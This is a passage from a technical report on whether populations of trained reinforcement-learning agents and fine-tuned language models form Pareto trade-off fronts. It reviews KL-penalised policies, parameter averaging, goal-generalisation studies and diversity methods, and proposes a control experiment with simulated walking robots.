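The last term is the same for every action, so it cancels when we subtract the log-probability of one fixed action from the others. The resulting log-odds are linear in the reward weights. Since those weights add up to one, each compromise's log-odds are the average of the specialists' log-odds, weighted by the reward weights. In log-odds, the front is therefore a flat simplex with one corner per reward, unless the specialists span fewer dimensions, as when three lie on one line.

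The biological proof used an identity for squared distances, and the KL version is

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_i) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_w) + c_w ,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the specialist for reward $i$ and $c_w$ does not depend on $q$. By the same argument as for distances, any policy other than $\pi_w$ is farther than $\pi_w$ from at least one specialist.

### Three actions, with and without the penalty

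Suppose an agent chooses among three actions. The first reward function gives them 2, 0 and 1.5, and the second gives them 0, 2 and 1.5. The reference policy gives each action probability 1/3, and the penalty strength is 1. If each reward has weight 1/2, the weighted rewards are 1, 1 and 1.5. The action probabilities are then proportional to $e^1$, $e^1$ and $e^{1.5}$, or about 0.27, 0.27 and 0.45.

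| Weight on the first reward | Choice without a penalty | Probabilities with the penalty | Log-odds of actions 1 and 2 against action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Action 2 | 0.08, 0.57, 0.35 | −1.5, 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Tie between 2 and 3 | 0.16, 0.42, 0.42 | −1, 0 |
| 0.5 | Action 3 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.45 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| 0.75 | Tie between 1 and 3 | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 | 0, −1 |
| 1 | Action 1 | 0.57, 0.08, 0.35 | 0.5, −1.5 |

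Without the penalty, the agent's choice jumps at weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and the population has three corners for two rewards. With the penalty, the agents' log-odds move along a straight line at a constant rate as the weights change. The same agents form a curve when plotted by their action probabilities, because both specialists take the third action 35 per cent of the time and the equal-weights agent takes it 45 per cent of the time.

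The penalty must also count as part of performance. The equal-weights agent averages 1.23 on each reward, whereas an agent that always takes the third action gets 1.5 on both. If performance is measured by reward alone, the penalised agents are not on the front, even though their log-odds form a perfect simplex.

A weaker penalty brings the jumps back. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that as the penalty shrinks, the policy concentrates on the output with the highest weighted reward. With a penalty of 0.1, the equal-weights agent in the example takes the third action about 99 per cent of the time. The agents' log-odds still form a line, now ten times as long, but their probabilities form three clumps with few agents between them.

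A stronger penalty straightens the curve. With a penalty of 10, the specialists take the third action 34.3 per cent of the time and the equal-weights agent 34.5 per cent. The penalty keeps the agents so close to the reference that they differ only slightly, and any smooth curve looks straight over a small enough range.

If researchers vary the penalty as well as the weights, the shape formed by the population gains a corner. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) shows that mixing the outputs of the reference model and a trained model, before they are turned into probabilities, amounts to changing the strength of the penalty. In log-odds, this change moves an agent along a straight line through the reference. In the example, the reference is at (0, 0) and the agents fill a triangle with the reference at one corner. An analyst might mistake that corner for a third task, but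 it is the behaviour the agents started with.

The other corners do not limit behaviour either. They exist only because the trainers stop at weights of 0 and 1. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined the predictions of a model trained to give better answers and one trained to give safer answers. With weights of 4 and −3, which lie outside the simplex, the combination scored −13.78 for harmlessness, compared with −8.26 for the first model alone. Going beyond the corner therefore produced more harmful answers, although neither model was trained to be harmful.

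Shi and colleagues also show why so little can be learned about the compromises from specialists when there is no penalty. Suppose there are four actions. The first is best for one reward and the second for the other, and each scores −1 on the reward it isn't best for. Of the other two actions, one earns ½ on both rewards and the other earns nothing. The specialists behave the same way whichever of these two is the good one, so nobody could work out the best compromise from them. With a penalty, each specialist takes every action some of the time, and it takes the good compromise more often than the useless one.

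In practice, mixing the specialists' predictions can work about as well as training a new model for each weighting. Shi and colleagues trained one version of Llama 2, an open language model, to summarise Reddit posts well and another to summarise them faithfully. Mixing the two models' predictions generally gave better trade-offs than training a model directly on weighted rewards. On another task, direct training was better at balancing harmlessness with humour. These experiments compare rewards, so they do not show whether the directly trained models lie on the predicted line.

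### Agents that take many steps

An agent that acts repeatedly has to consider what it can do after each action. Under a KL penalty, and without discounting, the value of reaching a state is

$$V = \beta \log \sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\, e^{Q(b)/\beta},$$

where $Q(b)$ is the value of taking action $b$ there. This is not linear in the reward weights, so the log-odds of earlier choices can bend.

Suppose the three-action choice is behind a door, staying outside earns nothing, and the reference policy enters half the time. With a penalty of 1, the log-odds of entering are 1.46 for both specialists but 1.20 for the equal-weights agent. If the three agents lay on a straight line, the equal-weights agent's log-odds would also be 1.46.

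The front here is curved but still continuous. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) proves this kind of continuity for one training algorithm when it stores the action probabilities for each state in a table. If the starting policy varies continuously with the preference weights and gives every action a nonzero probability, the policy still varies continuously after any finite number of updates.

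The line is straight again if the researcher measures the log-odds of complete courses of action, such as "enter, then take action 1", provided that chance doesn't affect the consequences of an action. A language model writing an answer meets this condition, unlike a robot that might slip, because each word the model chooses is simply added to the text.

### Averaging the networks themselves

A simplex could also appear among a network's own weights. Another name for these is parameters, which avoids confusion with the weights on rewards. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tune several copies of one network, each on a different reward, and then average the copies' parameters in any proportion. They prove that this gives the best compromise if the return for reward $i$ falls with the squared distance from the specialist's parameters $\theta_i$:

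$$R_i(\theta) = R_i(\theta_i) - \eta_i \lVert \theta - \theta_i \rVert^2 .$$

For rewards with weights $\mu_i$, the best parameters are

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i\, \eta_i\, \theta_i}{\sum_i \mu_i\, \eta_i} .$$

This is essentially the biological model with parameters in place of traits, and the formula for each specialist's share has the same form as Shoval and colleagues' formula.

If performance falls at different rates for different parameters, an average of the specialists may no longer be the best network. Rame and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the resulting loss for two rewards. Let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two rewards' rates of decline for any parameter, and suppose that each reward would fall by the same amount if the other reward's specialist replaced its own. With equal weights, averaging loses at most 2.8 per cent of that amount if $M = 2$, and 17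 per cent if $M = 10$.

In experiments with the language model LLaMA, one copy was tuned to write complete news summaries and another to write accurate ones. Averaging the two copies produced a front much like that of models trained separately on different weightings of the two goals. The area between the front and an ideal point (smaller is better) was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for separate training. For summaries of Reddit posts, averaging did slightly better, with an area of 1.176 against 1.186.

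An averaged network can earn almost as much reward as the best network without being close to it, because performance changes slowly with the parameters near its peak. Two networks can also behave identically while their parameters are far apart. Shi and colleagues give the example of attention layers, which compare words by multiplying two sets of numbers. Reversing the sign of both sets leaves every product unchanged, but averaging the original network with the altered one ruins performance. They also prove that, under a KL penalty, the best policy can lie outside the set of averaged networks.

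Averaging works best when the copies stay close to a common starting network. Rame and colleagues note that it fails for networks trained from scratch, and expect it to do worse when the rewards are strongly opposed. The common start need not create false corners, because agents fine-tuned separately from the same network are all equally related, as in the star-shaped family trees in which Sun and Zhang found no false fronts. Li and colleagues consider the assumption of squared distances too restrictive for MDPs in general.

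### How many dimensions the front can have

Even where a front bends, $m$ rewards give it at most $m-1$ dimensions, as with the biological front, provided that each weighting of the rewards has exactly one best agent and that this agent changes smoothly with the weights. Three rewards would therefore give at most a surface, however many traits a researcher measured.

Roy, So and Ma (2023), in *Optimization on Pareto sets*, prove that the best compromise depends smoothly on the weights when the losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed, are smooth and strongly convex. A strongly convex loss curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. At the best compromise the weighted slopes of the losses cancel, and because of the curvature, a small change in the weights moves this point only slightly. *All unconstrained strongly convex problems are weakly simplicial* (2021) proves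 that if the losses are strongly convex but not smooth, the front is still a continuous image of the simplex of weights. Weaker forms of convexity are not enough, since a function such as $e^x$ curves upwards everywhere but has no lowest point.

The front can also have fewer than $m-1$ dimensions in places. Hamada and colleagues construct three losses whose archetypes form a proper triangle, but whose front is two regions that touch at a single point. Whenever the second and third losses have equal weight, they offset each other and the best compromise is the first archetype, so a whole line of weightings gives the same point. Hamada and colleagues also prove that adding almost any small linear term to each loss removes such narrowing to a point if there are at least $m$ traits and more than $2m-4$.

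Neural-network training is generally not strongly convex. *ROM-based multiobjective optimization of elliptic PDEs via numerical continuation* (2019), an article on optimising physical systems, describes a version of the result that does not need convexity. Near any point that meets a technical condition, the candidates for the front, together with their weights, form a surface of $m-1$ dimensions. But the candidates include policies that are only locally optimal, and different surfaces may correspond to quite different ways of solving the same tasks.

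The technical condition can also fail when agents can vary in ways that don't affect any reward. If neither a robot's speed nor its energy use depends on how it holds its head, head position may depend on the random seed, and the population then varies along a dimension unrelated to any trade-off. A KL penalty prevents this by keeping behavior that doesn't affect reward the same as in the reference policy.

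Standard methods such as PCA can overestimate how many dimensions a front has. The sprinting robots' strategies lie along a one-dimensional path, but PCA would give three dimensions because the path turns in a new direction at each corner.

### Where a simplex should appear

Whether the theory predicts a simplex with one corner per reward depends on both the training method and the coordinates.

| Training | Coordinates | Prediction |
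|---|---|---|
| Weighted rewards, no penalty | Occupancy measure | Clumps at the corners of a polytope, often more corners than rewards |
| Weighted rewards with a fixed KL penalty, one step | Log-odds of actions | Flat simplex |
| The same, many steps | Log-odds of complete courses of action | Flat simplex if chance plays no part in the consequences |
| The same, many steps | Log-odds of single actions | Usually a continuous, curved front |
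| Weighted rewards with a strong KL penalty | Any trait that varies smoothly with the policy | Nearly flat simplex |
| Fine-tuning from a shared start | Network parameters | Roughly a simplex if the agents stay close together and the rewards curve similarly |

None of these results predicts that a population of walking robots trained without a penalty would form a triangle with straight edges when plotted by stride length and torso height. Such a triangle would need another explanation, such as mechanical limits or a performance function that happens to suit the biological model.

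Researchers can also look for a trade-off without relying on the shape in trait space. Pallasdies and colleagues describe a study that compared the branches of real nerve cells with computer-generated ones, scoring each on total wiring length and signal delay. The real cells lay close to the front in performance space. The main difficulty in doing this for agents would be estimating the best achievable returns.

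## What populations of trained agents look like

Nobody appears to have published the full test used in biology on a population of trained agents. That test would apply Pareto task inference to many agents, using shuffles that preserve which agent came from which network, and then check whether the agents near each corner are the best at some task. Researchers have done parts of this for other purposes. Some researchers trained robots on rewards they knew to compete, while others varied the training with no particular trade-off in mind.

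### Robots trained on competing rewards

In *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and colleagues found separate families of policies for walking robots, which are the closest thing so far to a map of a trade-off front for trained agents. They argue that no single continuous family can represent the best compromises well. The main alternative to their method was to train one general policy and adapt it to each weighting of the rewards. A policy adapted this way to make a four-legged robot run as fast as possible often leaves it slower than it could have been. Xu and colleagues still obtain a continuous set of solutions by interpolating between the policies they trained.

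Ancestry could also explain the families. Xu and colleagues use an evolutionary algorithm, which trains new policies from promising earlier ones. Two networks may have similar weights because they descend from the same earlier network, just as drifting species cluster around their ancestors. Different lineages could then keep different gaits even if a continuous range of equally good gaits existed between them.

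The two-legged walker has four families for two rewards. If the families come from the tasks, this fits the theory of weighted rewards, which allows more corners than rewards, better than it fits the biologists' theorem. But the match is loose, because the theory of weighted rewards is exact only for finite environments.

Later methods do not settle the matter. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) describes the traditional approach as a search for many separate policies that together approximate the whole Pareto set. Such a search returns separate networks whether or not the best behaviours form a continuous set. *Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats each policy as one compromise between objectives and leaves the choice among them to the user.

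Researchers in this field usually score a set of policies by its hypervolume, the volume of performance space between the policies and a fixed point representing very poor returns. Hypervolume is calculated only from returns, so two populations of robots with quite different gaits can have the same score. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) therefore asked in *Navigating Trade-offs* whether policies with similar returns also behave alike.

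Osika and colleagues' main example was a simulated car on a motorway, with rewards for going fast, avoiding collisions and keeping to the right. They tried 1,000 weightings of these rewards and discarded every policy that another one dominated, which left 12. All 12 avoided collisions, so the remaining trade-off was between speed and keeping right. To describe a policy's behaviour, they ran it 50 times and picked the five situations in which its choice of action mattered most, measured by the gap between its predicted returns for the best and worst actions.

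They then grouped the 12 policies twice, once by their returns and once by these five situations. To compare the groupings they used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. Most values were close to 0. Three of the policies were fast and had similar returns, but videos showed that two of them overtook readily while the third stayed far behind the car in front.

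If the policies had formed a line in trait space, with the fastest at one end and those that kept right at the other, the two groupings should mostly have agreed. The result is therefore evidence against a simple line, but it is weak evidence, because there were only twelve policies and the measure of behaviour is crude. It compares one policy's first important situation with another's first, then the second with the second, and so on, so two cars that drive in the same way could look very different because they met different traffic.

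The drop from 1,000 weightings to 12 policies may be due to noisy estimates rather than to the jumps that the theory predicts, where many weightings lead to the same few strategies. Osika and colleagues estimated each policy's returns from only five runs before discarding the dominated ones, so a policy whose returns were high by chance could have eliminated others that were just as good.

### Agents trained on one goal after another

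The largest relevant population comes from a study of goals, not trade-offs. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) wanted to predict what an agent will pursue in new situations from the sequence of goals it was trained on. Their agents navigated randomly generated mazes on an 8 × 8 grid, which they saw as images. In each maze, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a particular object, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it.

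The training goals came in three colours and four shapes, which gave 12 objects and 12 agents trained on a single goal. Brown and Young then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy on a second goal, one of the red or black objects, which brought the total to 108 agents. They also added agents trained with a distractor in the maze, an object that earned no reward, for a total of 298. They report 190 different training sequences, but this figure seems to cover only the agents with distractors.

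They tested every agent in mazes with two objects. The full set of objects included two new shapes and the colour green, which had appeared only on distractors. The four colours and six shapes make 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. For each pair, they ran 100 mazes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

Nothing in the training required consistent choices between two objects, but the agents mostly made them. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as chess organisations do for players. If objects A and B have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A is

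$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}} .$$

An object with a 200-point lead has a 76 per cent probability of being preferred. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs identified the preferred object in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. So 24 numbers can summarise one agent's choices among 276 pairs. The population could still vary in many dimensions, because each of the 298 agents could have its own unrelated set of 24 scores.

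The evidence about the population comes from a second model, which predicts an agent's choices from its training alone. The model describes an agent by ten hidden numbers, $w$, although the agent's network has 4.8 million weights. An object's value to the agent is $\phi \cdot S w$, where $\phi$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the object's colour and shape. The matrix $S$, which is the same for all agents, describes how easily they learn to pursue each feature and how far learning about one feature carries over to another.

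The model simulates training by adjusting $w$ until the agent pursues its goal reliably. If there is no distractor and training runs to completion, a stage that starts from $w_0$ ends at

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^\top \phi \rVert^2}\, S^\top \phi ,$$

where $\phi$ now describes the goal and $1/\tau$ is the value that the goal has at the end of training. The fraction contains the shortfall between that target and the goal's present value. Each stage makes up the shortfall by raising the value of the goal's features, and the features that agents learn most easily rise the most.

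In a simplified case, the target is 1, agents learn all features equally easily, and no learning carries over between features. Each stage then splits the shortfall equally between the goal's colour and its shape.

| Training | Value of red | Value of blue | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
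| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The real agents showed all the patterns in the table. Agents trained first on a blue diamond still pursued blue objects and diamonds after training on a red cross. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent that already pursues red things gets most of its reward for reaching a red cross without learning anything about crosses. The order of the goals therefore mattered when they shared a feature but made no strong difference otherwise.

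Shape usually guided the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses were the easiest feature to learn, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, was the hardest.

Brown and Young measured the model's error as the KL divergence between its predictions and the agents' choices. They compared the model with simpler models and with scores fitted directly to each agent's choices.

| Basis of the prediction | Error |
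|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| The last goal only | 0.204 |
| All goals, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| All goals in order (the full model) | 0.151 |
| Each agent's choices, with one value per colour and shape | 0.125 |
| Each agent's choices, with one value per object | 0.092 |

The model does well for its size. It uses 57 fitted numbers for the whole population, while the models in the last two rows use 2,980 and 7,152. It predicted the choices of agents trained on two goals after being fitted only to agents trained on one. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of pairs, or 79.0 per cent when Brown and Young excluded cases where the agent reached neither object. Earlier goals matter, since a model that used only the last goal did much worse. Including the order of the goals improved predictions little on average.

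So the agents' preferences vary in few dimensions compared with the number of measurements. When Brown and Young increased the number of hidden variables, the error fell until there were eight and then stayed level. The design of the task largely explains this number. Every object combined one colour and one shape, and the agents met eight features in training: four colours, counting the green distractors, and four shapes. If the objects had differed in twenty ways, the same kind of agent might well have needed twenty variables.

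Brown and Young did not look for corners, but their data are public, so others could. Agents trained on a single goal would probably stand apart from one another because each pursued a different object, so their separation would reflect the list of goals. Ancestry could also produce corners, because early goals persist and make related agents alike. The 96 agents with two goals and no distractor belong to 12 families of eight, each descended from one of the original agents.

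The goals also show little sign of competing. In the simplified case, the agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross values the red cross at 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, as much as the specialist does, and it values the blue diamond just as highly. It gave up nothing to become a generalist, so it does not lie between two specialists on a front. The real agents resemble the simplified one in one respect, since those trained on more features pursued more kinds of object. The goals conflict only when both objects are in the maze and the agent has to choose which to reach first, and no training stage rewarded both.

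Brown and Young acknowledge other limits. They trained each agent with only one random seed, so they could separate the effect of a training sequence from luck only by averaging over many similar sequences. All the agents used the same learning algorithm and the same type of image-processing network, which is known to favour shape over colour. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This works for coloured shapes, but it would not fit an agent that likes red crosses and dislikes all other red things.

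### Squeezing policies into a few numbers

Unlike mazes with coloured shapes, a walking robot has no short list of features. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the behaviours available to a robot are still low-dimensional, and that the environment, rather than the size of the network, determines the number of dimensions.

Tenedini and colleagues first generated up to 100,000 networks with random weights and kept the roughly 10% whose actions differed most from those of their neighbours. They then trained an autoencoder, in which one network compresses a policy's weights into a few numbers and a second turns those numbers back into a full set of weights. The reconstructed policy had to take similar actions to the original, but its weights could differ. They used rewards only afterwards, to check whether the compressed space still contained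 policies that were good at various tasks.

| Simulated system | Tasks used for checking | Dimensions tried |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a weak car in a valley | Reach the right hill; reach the left hill; go fast; get high | 1, 2, 3 |
| Reacher, an arm with two joints | Move the fingertip fast, clockwise, anticlockwise, or in and out | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Go forward; go backward; stand still; jump | 5, 8, 16 |
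| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Go forward; go backward; flip forward; flip backward | 5, 8, 16 |

The largest Mountain Car networks have roughly 100,000 weights. When each network was compressed to a single number, some of the decoded policies still reached the right hill as well as those in the original collection. When the goal was to go fast, one dimension preserved between 68 and 79 per cent of the original performance, and three preserved practically all of it. HalfCheetah needed more dimensions. With five, the decoded policies achieved 54 per cent of the original performance at forward flips, and it took 16 to match or exceed the original.

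The researchers chose these numbers and did not measure how many dimensions the behaviours have. A small number is also less restrictive than it seems, because the decoder can turn a one-dimensional code into a winding curve that passes close to many unrelated behaviours. The result supports the claim that a few numbers can index a robot's behaviours, but it does not show that the behaviours lie on a line or a flat surface. Any corners in the compressed version would mean little, as with non-linear archetypal analysis.

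The more basic difficulty is that these networks had random weights, so they had not been selected for performance on any task. They are most useful as a control group for studying trade-offs. If untrained policies can already fit into a few dimensions, finding the same in trained policies is no evidence that competition between tasks caused it.

The dimensions also depend on what counts as similar behaviour. In a follow-up, *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026) point out that two robots that respond almost identically at each moment may end up in different places, because small differences in action can accumulate. They therefore compared policies by the states each one visited. From 50,000 random networks they kept the 5 per cent that contributed most to the variety of states, then trained the autoencoder so that the decoded policies, taken together,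 would visit the same states as the originals.

The change mattered most for Hopper. When Fraschini and colleagues compressed Hopper's policies into two dimensions by matching actions, poor policies filled most of the map in no clear order. When they matched states instead, good policies gathered in connected regions. Both maps had two dimensions, so the difference came from the choice of policies and the measure of similarity. However, Fraschini and colleagues judged the maps by eye and used more dimensions when they trained Hopper on actual tasks.

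A mathematical result looks at first like an explanation for all this. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, proved an upper limit on the dimensions of the states that agents reach within a short time from a given starting state. If an action consists of $d_a$ numbers, these states lie close to a surface with at most

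$$2 d_a + 1$$

dimensions, however many numbers describe the state. Each component of the action pushes the state in one direction. The effect of the push changes as the state changes, which adds a second direction for each component. The final 1 is for the way the state would drift without any push. A simulated cheetah with motors at six joints therefore reaches states on a surface of at most 13 dimensions.

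The proof assumes an environment without chance events and a network with one very wide hidden layer, trained in very small steps. Tiwari and colleagues also estimated the dimension of the set of states that trained agents visited in four standard robot simulations, and every estimate was below the limit.

The theorem limits where agents can go, but a population of agents can have many more dimensions than the states they visit. For example, a straight road is one-dimensional, but drivers can differ in how long they spend on each of its thousand stretches, which gives about a thousand ways to vary. The theorem also has no bearing on corners or trade-offs.

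### Varied agents that are far from the best

None of the work so far shows how much trained agents differ when nobody tries to make them differ. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of 32 agents for each of four simulated robots. Agents in the first group differed only in their random seeds. In the second, each agent received extra credit for moving its behaviour away from that of similar agents with high returns. Behaviour was defined as the share of time that each foot spent on the ground.

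The table shows the effective number of distinct behaviours in each group, which would be 1 if all the agents walked the same way and 32 if they all walked very differently. Hedayatian and colleagues left out the worst agents, usually those that earned less than a tenth of the best return on the task.

| Robot | Distinct behaviours: seeds only | Distinct behaviours: pushed apart | Average return: seeds only | Average return: pushed apart |
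|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.10 | 1.82 | 3,683 | 3,011 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.04 | 6.02 | 9,125 | 4,419 |
| Humanoid | 1.28 | 6.38 | 6,744 | 6,130 |
| Walker2D | 1.15 | 4.59 | 6,191 | 4,035 |

The agents that differed only in their seeds converged on nearly the same gait. If such a population were trained on one reward and plotted by foot contact, the points would form a small cluster, too tight to have a meaningful shape. The theory of fronts implies this result for a single task, which has one archetype and no trade-offs. Researchers looking for a front therefore have to vary more than the seed.

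The agents trained to differ from one another resemble the butterflies that breeders selected away from their natural line. They show that the robots can move with gaits that ordinary training leaves out, so mechanical limits do not explain why those gaits are missing. These gaits usually get lower returns. On HalfCheetah the average return fell by half, though the best of these agents reached 9,536, compared with 10,185 for the best ordinarily trained agent.

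Hedayatian and colleagues scored the robots on a single reward, and the fast robots scored higher than the slow ones, so this difference in reward is not a trade-off in the biologists' sense. The low returns show that training discards unusual gaits, which matches the theory's claim about selection, but they give no reason to expect a line or a triangle.

The shape of a diversity-seeking population also depends on the measurements its designers chose. They used two foot measurements for three of the robots and four for Ant, so the plotted populations could have at most that many dimensions. Each measurement is a share of time between 0 and 1, which confines robots with two feet to a square. Methods that try to fill the square evenly will tend to put agents near its four corners, but those corners reflect the limits of the measurements rather than specialization.

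The number of poor agents a researcher keeps also makes a large difference. Older diversity-seeking methods store the best policy found in each of many small regions of behaviour space. On Ant, with no minimum return, two of these methods produced far more varied collections than the new one. Many of their robots stood almost still with different combinations of legs in the air, collecting a reward for not falling over. The variety fell sharply when Hedayatian and colleagues raised the minimum return. A polytope fitted to the full collection would mostly have described ways of standing still.

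Ordinary training, however, can lead every agent to the same inferior strategy. In the video game *Seaquest*, agents that differed only in their random seed all patrolled near the sea floor. When agents were trained to behave differently from one another, some moved into shallower water, and in four of five repetitions the best agent of the group played just below the surface and scored higher than any of the ordinary agents. A researcher who treated the ordinary agents as the archetype for a high score would have put the archetype in the wrong place.

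Agents can also vary with little loss of performance. Hedayatian and colleagues trained small groups of language models to solve mathematics problems in different styles, varying, for example, how much code they wrote or how often they checked their work. With Qwen3, accuracy was 41.3 per cent for the varied group and 42.3 per cent for the ordinary one. A simple classifier could tell which member had written a solution 82 per cent of the time in the varied group, compared with 41 per cent in the ordinary group. The differences were mostly in presentation. Such traits add dimensions to a population without creating trade-offs between tasks, because they barely affect the reward.

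Govoni and colleagues would call this a top-down way of producing diversity, because the trainers reward difference directly. They consider it implausible as a model of animals and propose using reinforcement learning to study how individual differences arise from the bottom up. They list nine mechanisms, including competing objectives, random exploration, interaction with other agents, and early experiences that shape later learning, as the maze agents' first goals did.

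The proposal contains no experiments. It draws on earlier simulations in which members of the same team used evolutionary algorithms and found a range of strategies that performed equally well. In one simulation, the agents' visual acuity was a key factor in how much their strategies varied. Equal performance at one task would make these differences neutral rather than trade-offs. Govoni and colleagues add that nobody has tested whether the variety would remain if each agent learned individually by reinforcement. The robots that differed only in their random seeds learned nearly identical gaits, which suggests that most of the variety would disappear for at least some tasks.

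## A test that could tell a trade-off front from a look-alike

Each side in the dispute over Pareto task inference has described the evidence it would accept. Sun and Zhang want a plan fixed before the analysis, unrelated individuals, and a demonstration that optimisation explains the variation that remains after controlling for relatedness. They write that no study has given such a demonstration. Adler and colleagues want reasonable processing, full disclosure of every step, and independent experiments that treat each corner as a hypothesis. Researchers can meet all these demands with trained agents, because they can measure performance directly and repeat the training.

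Biologists have already done part of this test on jaws. *Increasing morphological disparity and decreasing optimality for jaw speed and strength* calculated the speed and strength of theoretical jaw shapes, found the Pareto front among them, and ranked real species against it. It reports that jaws became less optimal as jawed vertebrates diversified. *Widespread convergence towards functional optimization in the lower jaws of crocodile-line archosaurs* used the same approach and found the opposite trend in relatives of crocodiles. A test based on measured performance can therefore show a trend either toward or away from optimality.

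This report proposes the following test, which nobody has carried out. Researchers would train 210 simulated walking robots, each starting from its own random weights, on rewards for speed, saving energy and jumping high. A third of the robots would train on one reward, a third on two and a third on all three, with randomly drawn weightings. The researchers would fit a polytope to the robots' traits without looking at their returns, then measure how well each robot performs.

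### Choosing the traits

A simple rule is to measure only traits that appear in no reward formula, such as stride length, the timing of footfalls and the range of each joint. The returns cannot serve as traits, because undominated agents form a front in performance space by definition. Average forward speed has the same problem, because it is the speed return in other units.

Such traits also reveal differences that returns do not. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe a controller that only switches a robot's motors fully on or fully off. Its returns match those of conventional controllers in standard simulations, but it could damage a real robot.

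Every kind of trait can create a false shape or hide a real one.

| Traits | How they can create a shape | How they can hide one |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in each kind of state | The shares add up to 100 per cent, which confines all agents to a simplex | A rare but decisive state barely changes the shares |
| Action frequencies | Agents that behave alike look different if they would act differently in states they never reach | Agents that differ at one crucial moment look the same |
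| Preferences in new situations | Frequencies pile up at 0 and 100 per cent, which gives a box with corners | The situations may not involve the tasks that compete |
| Network activations | Agents from one starting network resemble each other and form clumps | Separately trained networks have no matching neurons, so similar agents look unrelated |

The problems with actions come from Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*. In one of their examples, two agents choose nearly the same actions, but only one of them ever goes through a doorway to the other half of the world. They recommend comparing the states that agents visit. Their method pools the states from all agents and fits a set of bell curves to the pool. For each agent it then moves the centre $\mu_k$ of each curve towards the states that this agent visited nearby:

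$$\hat\mu_k = \frac{n_k}{n_k + r}\,\bar s_k + \frac{r}{n_k + r}\,\mu_k .$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of nearby visits, $\bar s_k$ is their average, and $r$ sets how many visits it takes to move the centre. The list of moved centres is the agent's position in trait space.

This method captures doorways, but it can turn a straight line into a curve. Suppose one agent spends 90 of every 100 steps near a wall, at an average distance of 1 metre, and another spends 10 of every 100 there, at an average of 2 metres. An agent that copies each of them in half of its episodes averages 1.1 metres rather than the midpoint of 1.5. The method also requires all agents to act in the same environment, so researchers who vary the environment during training need a common one for measurement.

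Preferences have a similar problem of scale, so scores are safer to use than choice frequencies. On the chess-style scores that Brown and Young used, evenly spaced leads of 0, 400 and 800 points correspond to choosing the favourite 50, 91 and 99 per cent of the time.

For the walking robots, the gait measurements should be the main traits, and the states the robots visit should serve as a check. Edges that are straight in one description may be curved in the other, but if the corners are real, mostly the same robots should be nearest to them in both.

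### Populations that isolate each cause

Each control population also needs 210 agents, since a smaller one might fail to show a triangle merely because of its size.

**Untrained robots.** If robots with random weights fill the same polytope, the polytope comes from the robot's body or from the measurements. But most untrained robots fall over, so they explore little of trait space. The MAP-Elites algorithm, which *Scaling Policy Gradient Quality-Diversity with Massive Parallelization via Behavioral Variations* (2025) describes, explores more. It keeps the best agent found in each small region of trait space and searches by altering copies of those agents. Researchers could run it with no aim except staying upright. If it fills a region that the trained robots leave empty, the body can reach that region, so training must have emptied it.

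**Robots that differ only in their seeds** should form a small, round cloud. If they form a triangle with the same corners as the main population, as Sun and Zhang's repeated samples of normal yeast did, noise or differences between batches probably caused the triangle.

In one control, the robots' rewards do not conflict. All three rewards count at every moment in the main population, but here a coloured lamp shows which one counts, and the weighting determines how long each lamp shines. A robot can learn to run under the red lamp, rest under the blue one and jump under the green one without giving anything up. But a robot that has only seen the red lamp will probably run under all three.

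If researchers then measure every robot's average gait with each lamp on for a third of the time, the robots that have learned only one lamp will fall at three corners and those that have learned all three will fall in the middle. ParTI will probably report a triangle. Researchers could tell only from the returns that the robots in the middle do each job as well as the specialists. This control is the most important because the triangle's corners match real tasks even though no trade-off exists.

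**Robots with shared starting networks.** Researchers train 42 robots from each of five networks that have already learned different gaits, using the same 42 reward weightings in every family. A robot's ancestry is then unrelated to its rewards, so researchers can separate the effects of ancestry and rewards by shuffling traits within families, as in sibling swap.

### Testing performance

With robots, researchers can look for all three results that Shoval and colleagues said would count against their theory: a generalist that beats a specialist, a mutant that is better at everything, and an inferior mutant whose descendants fail to improve.

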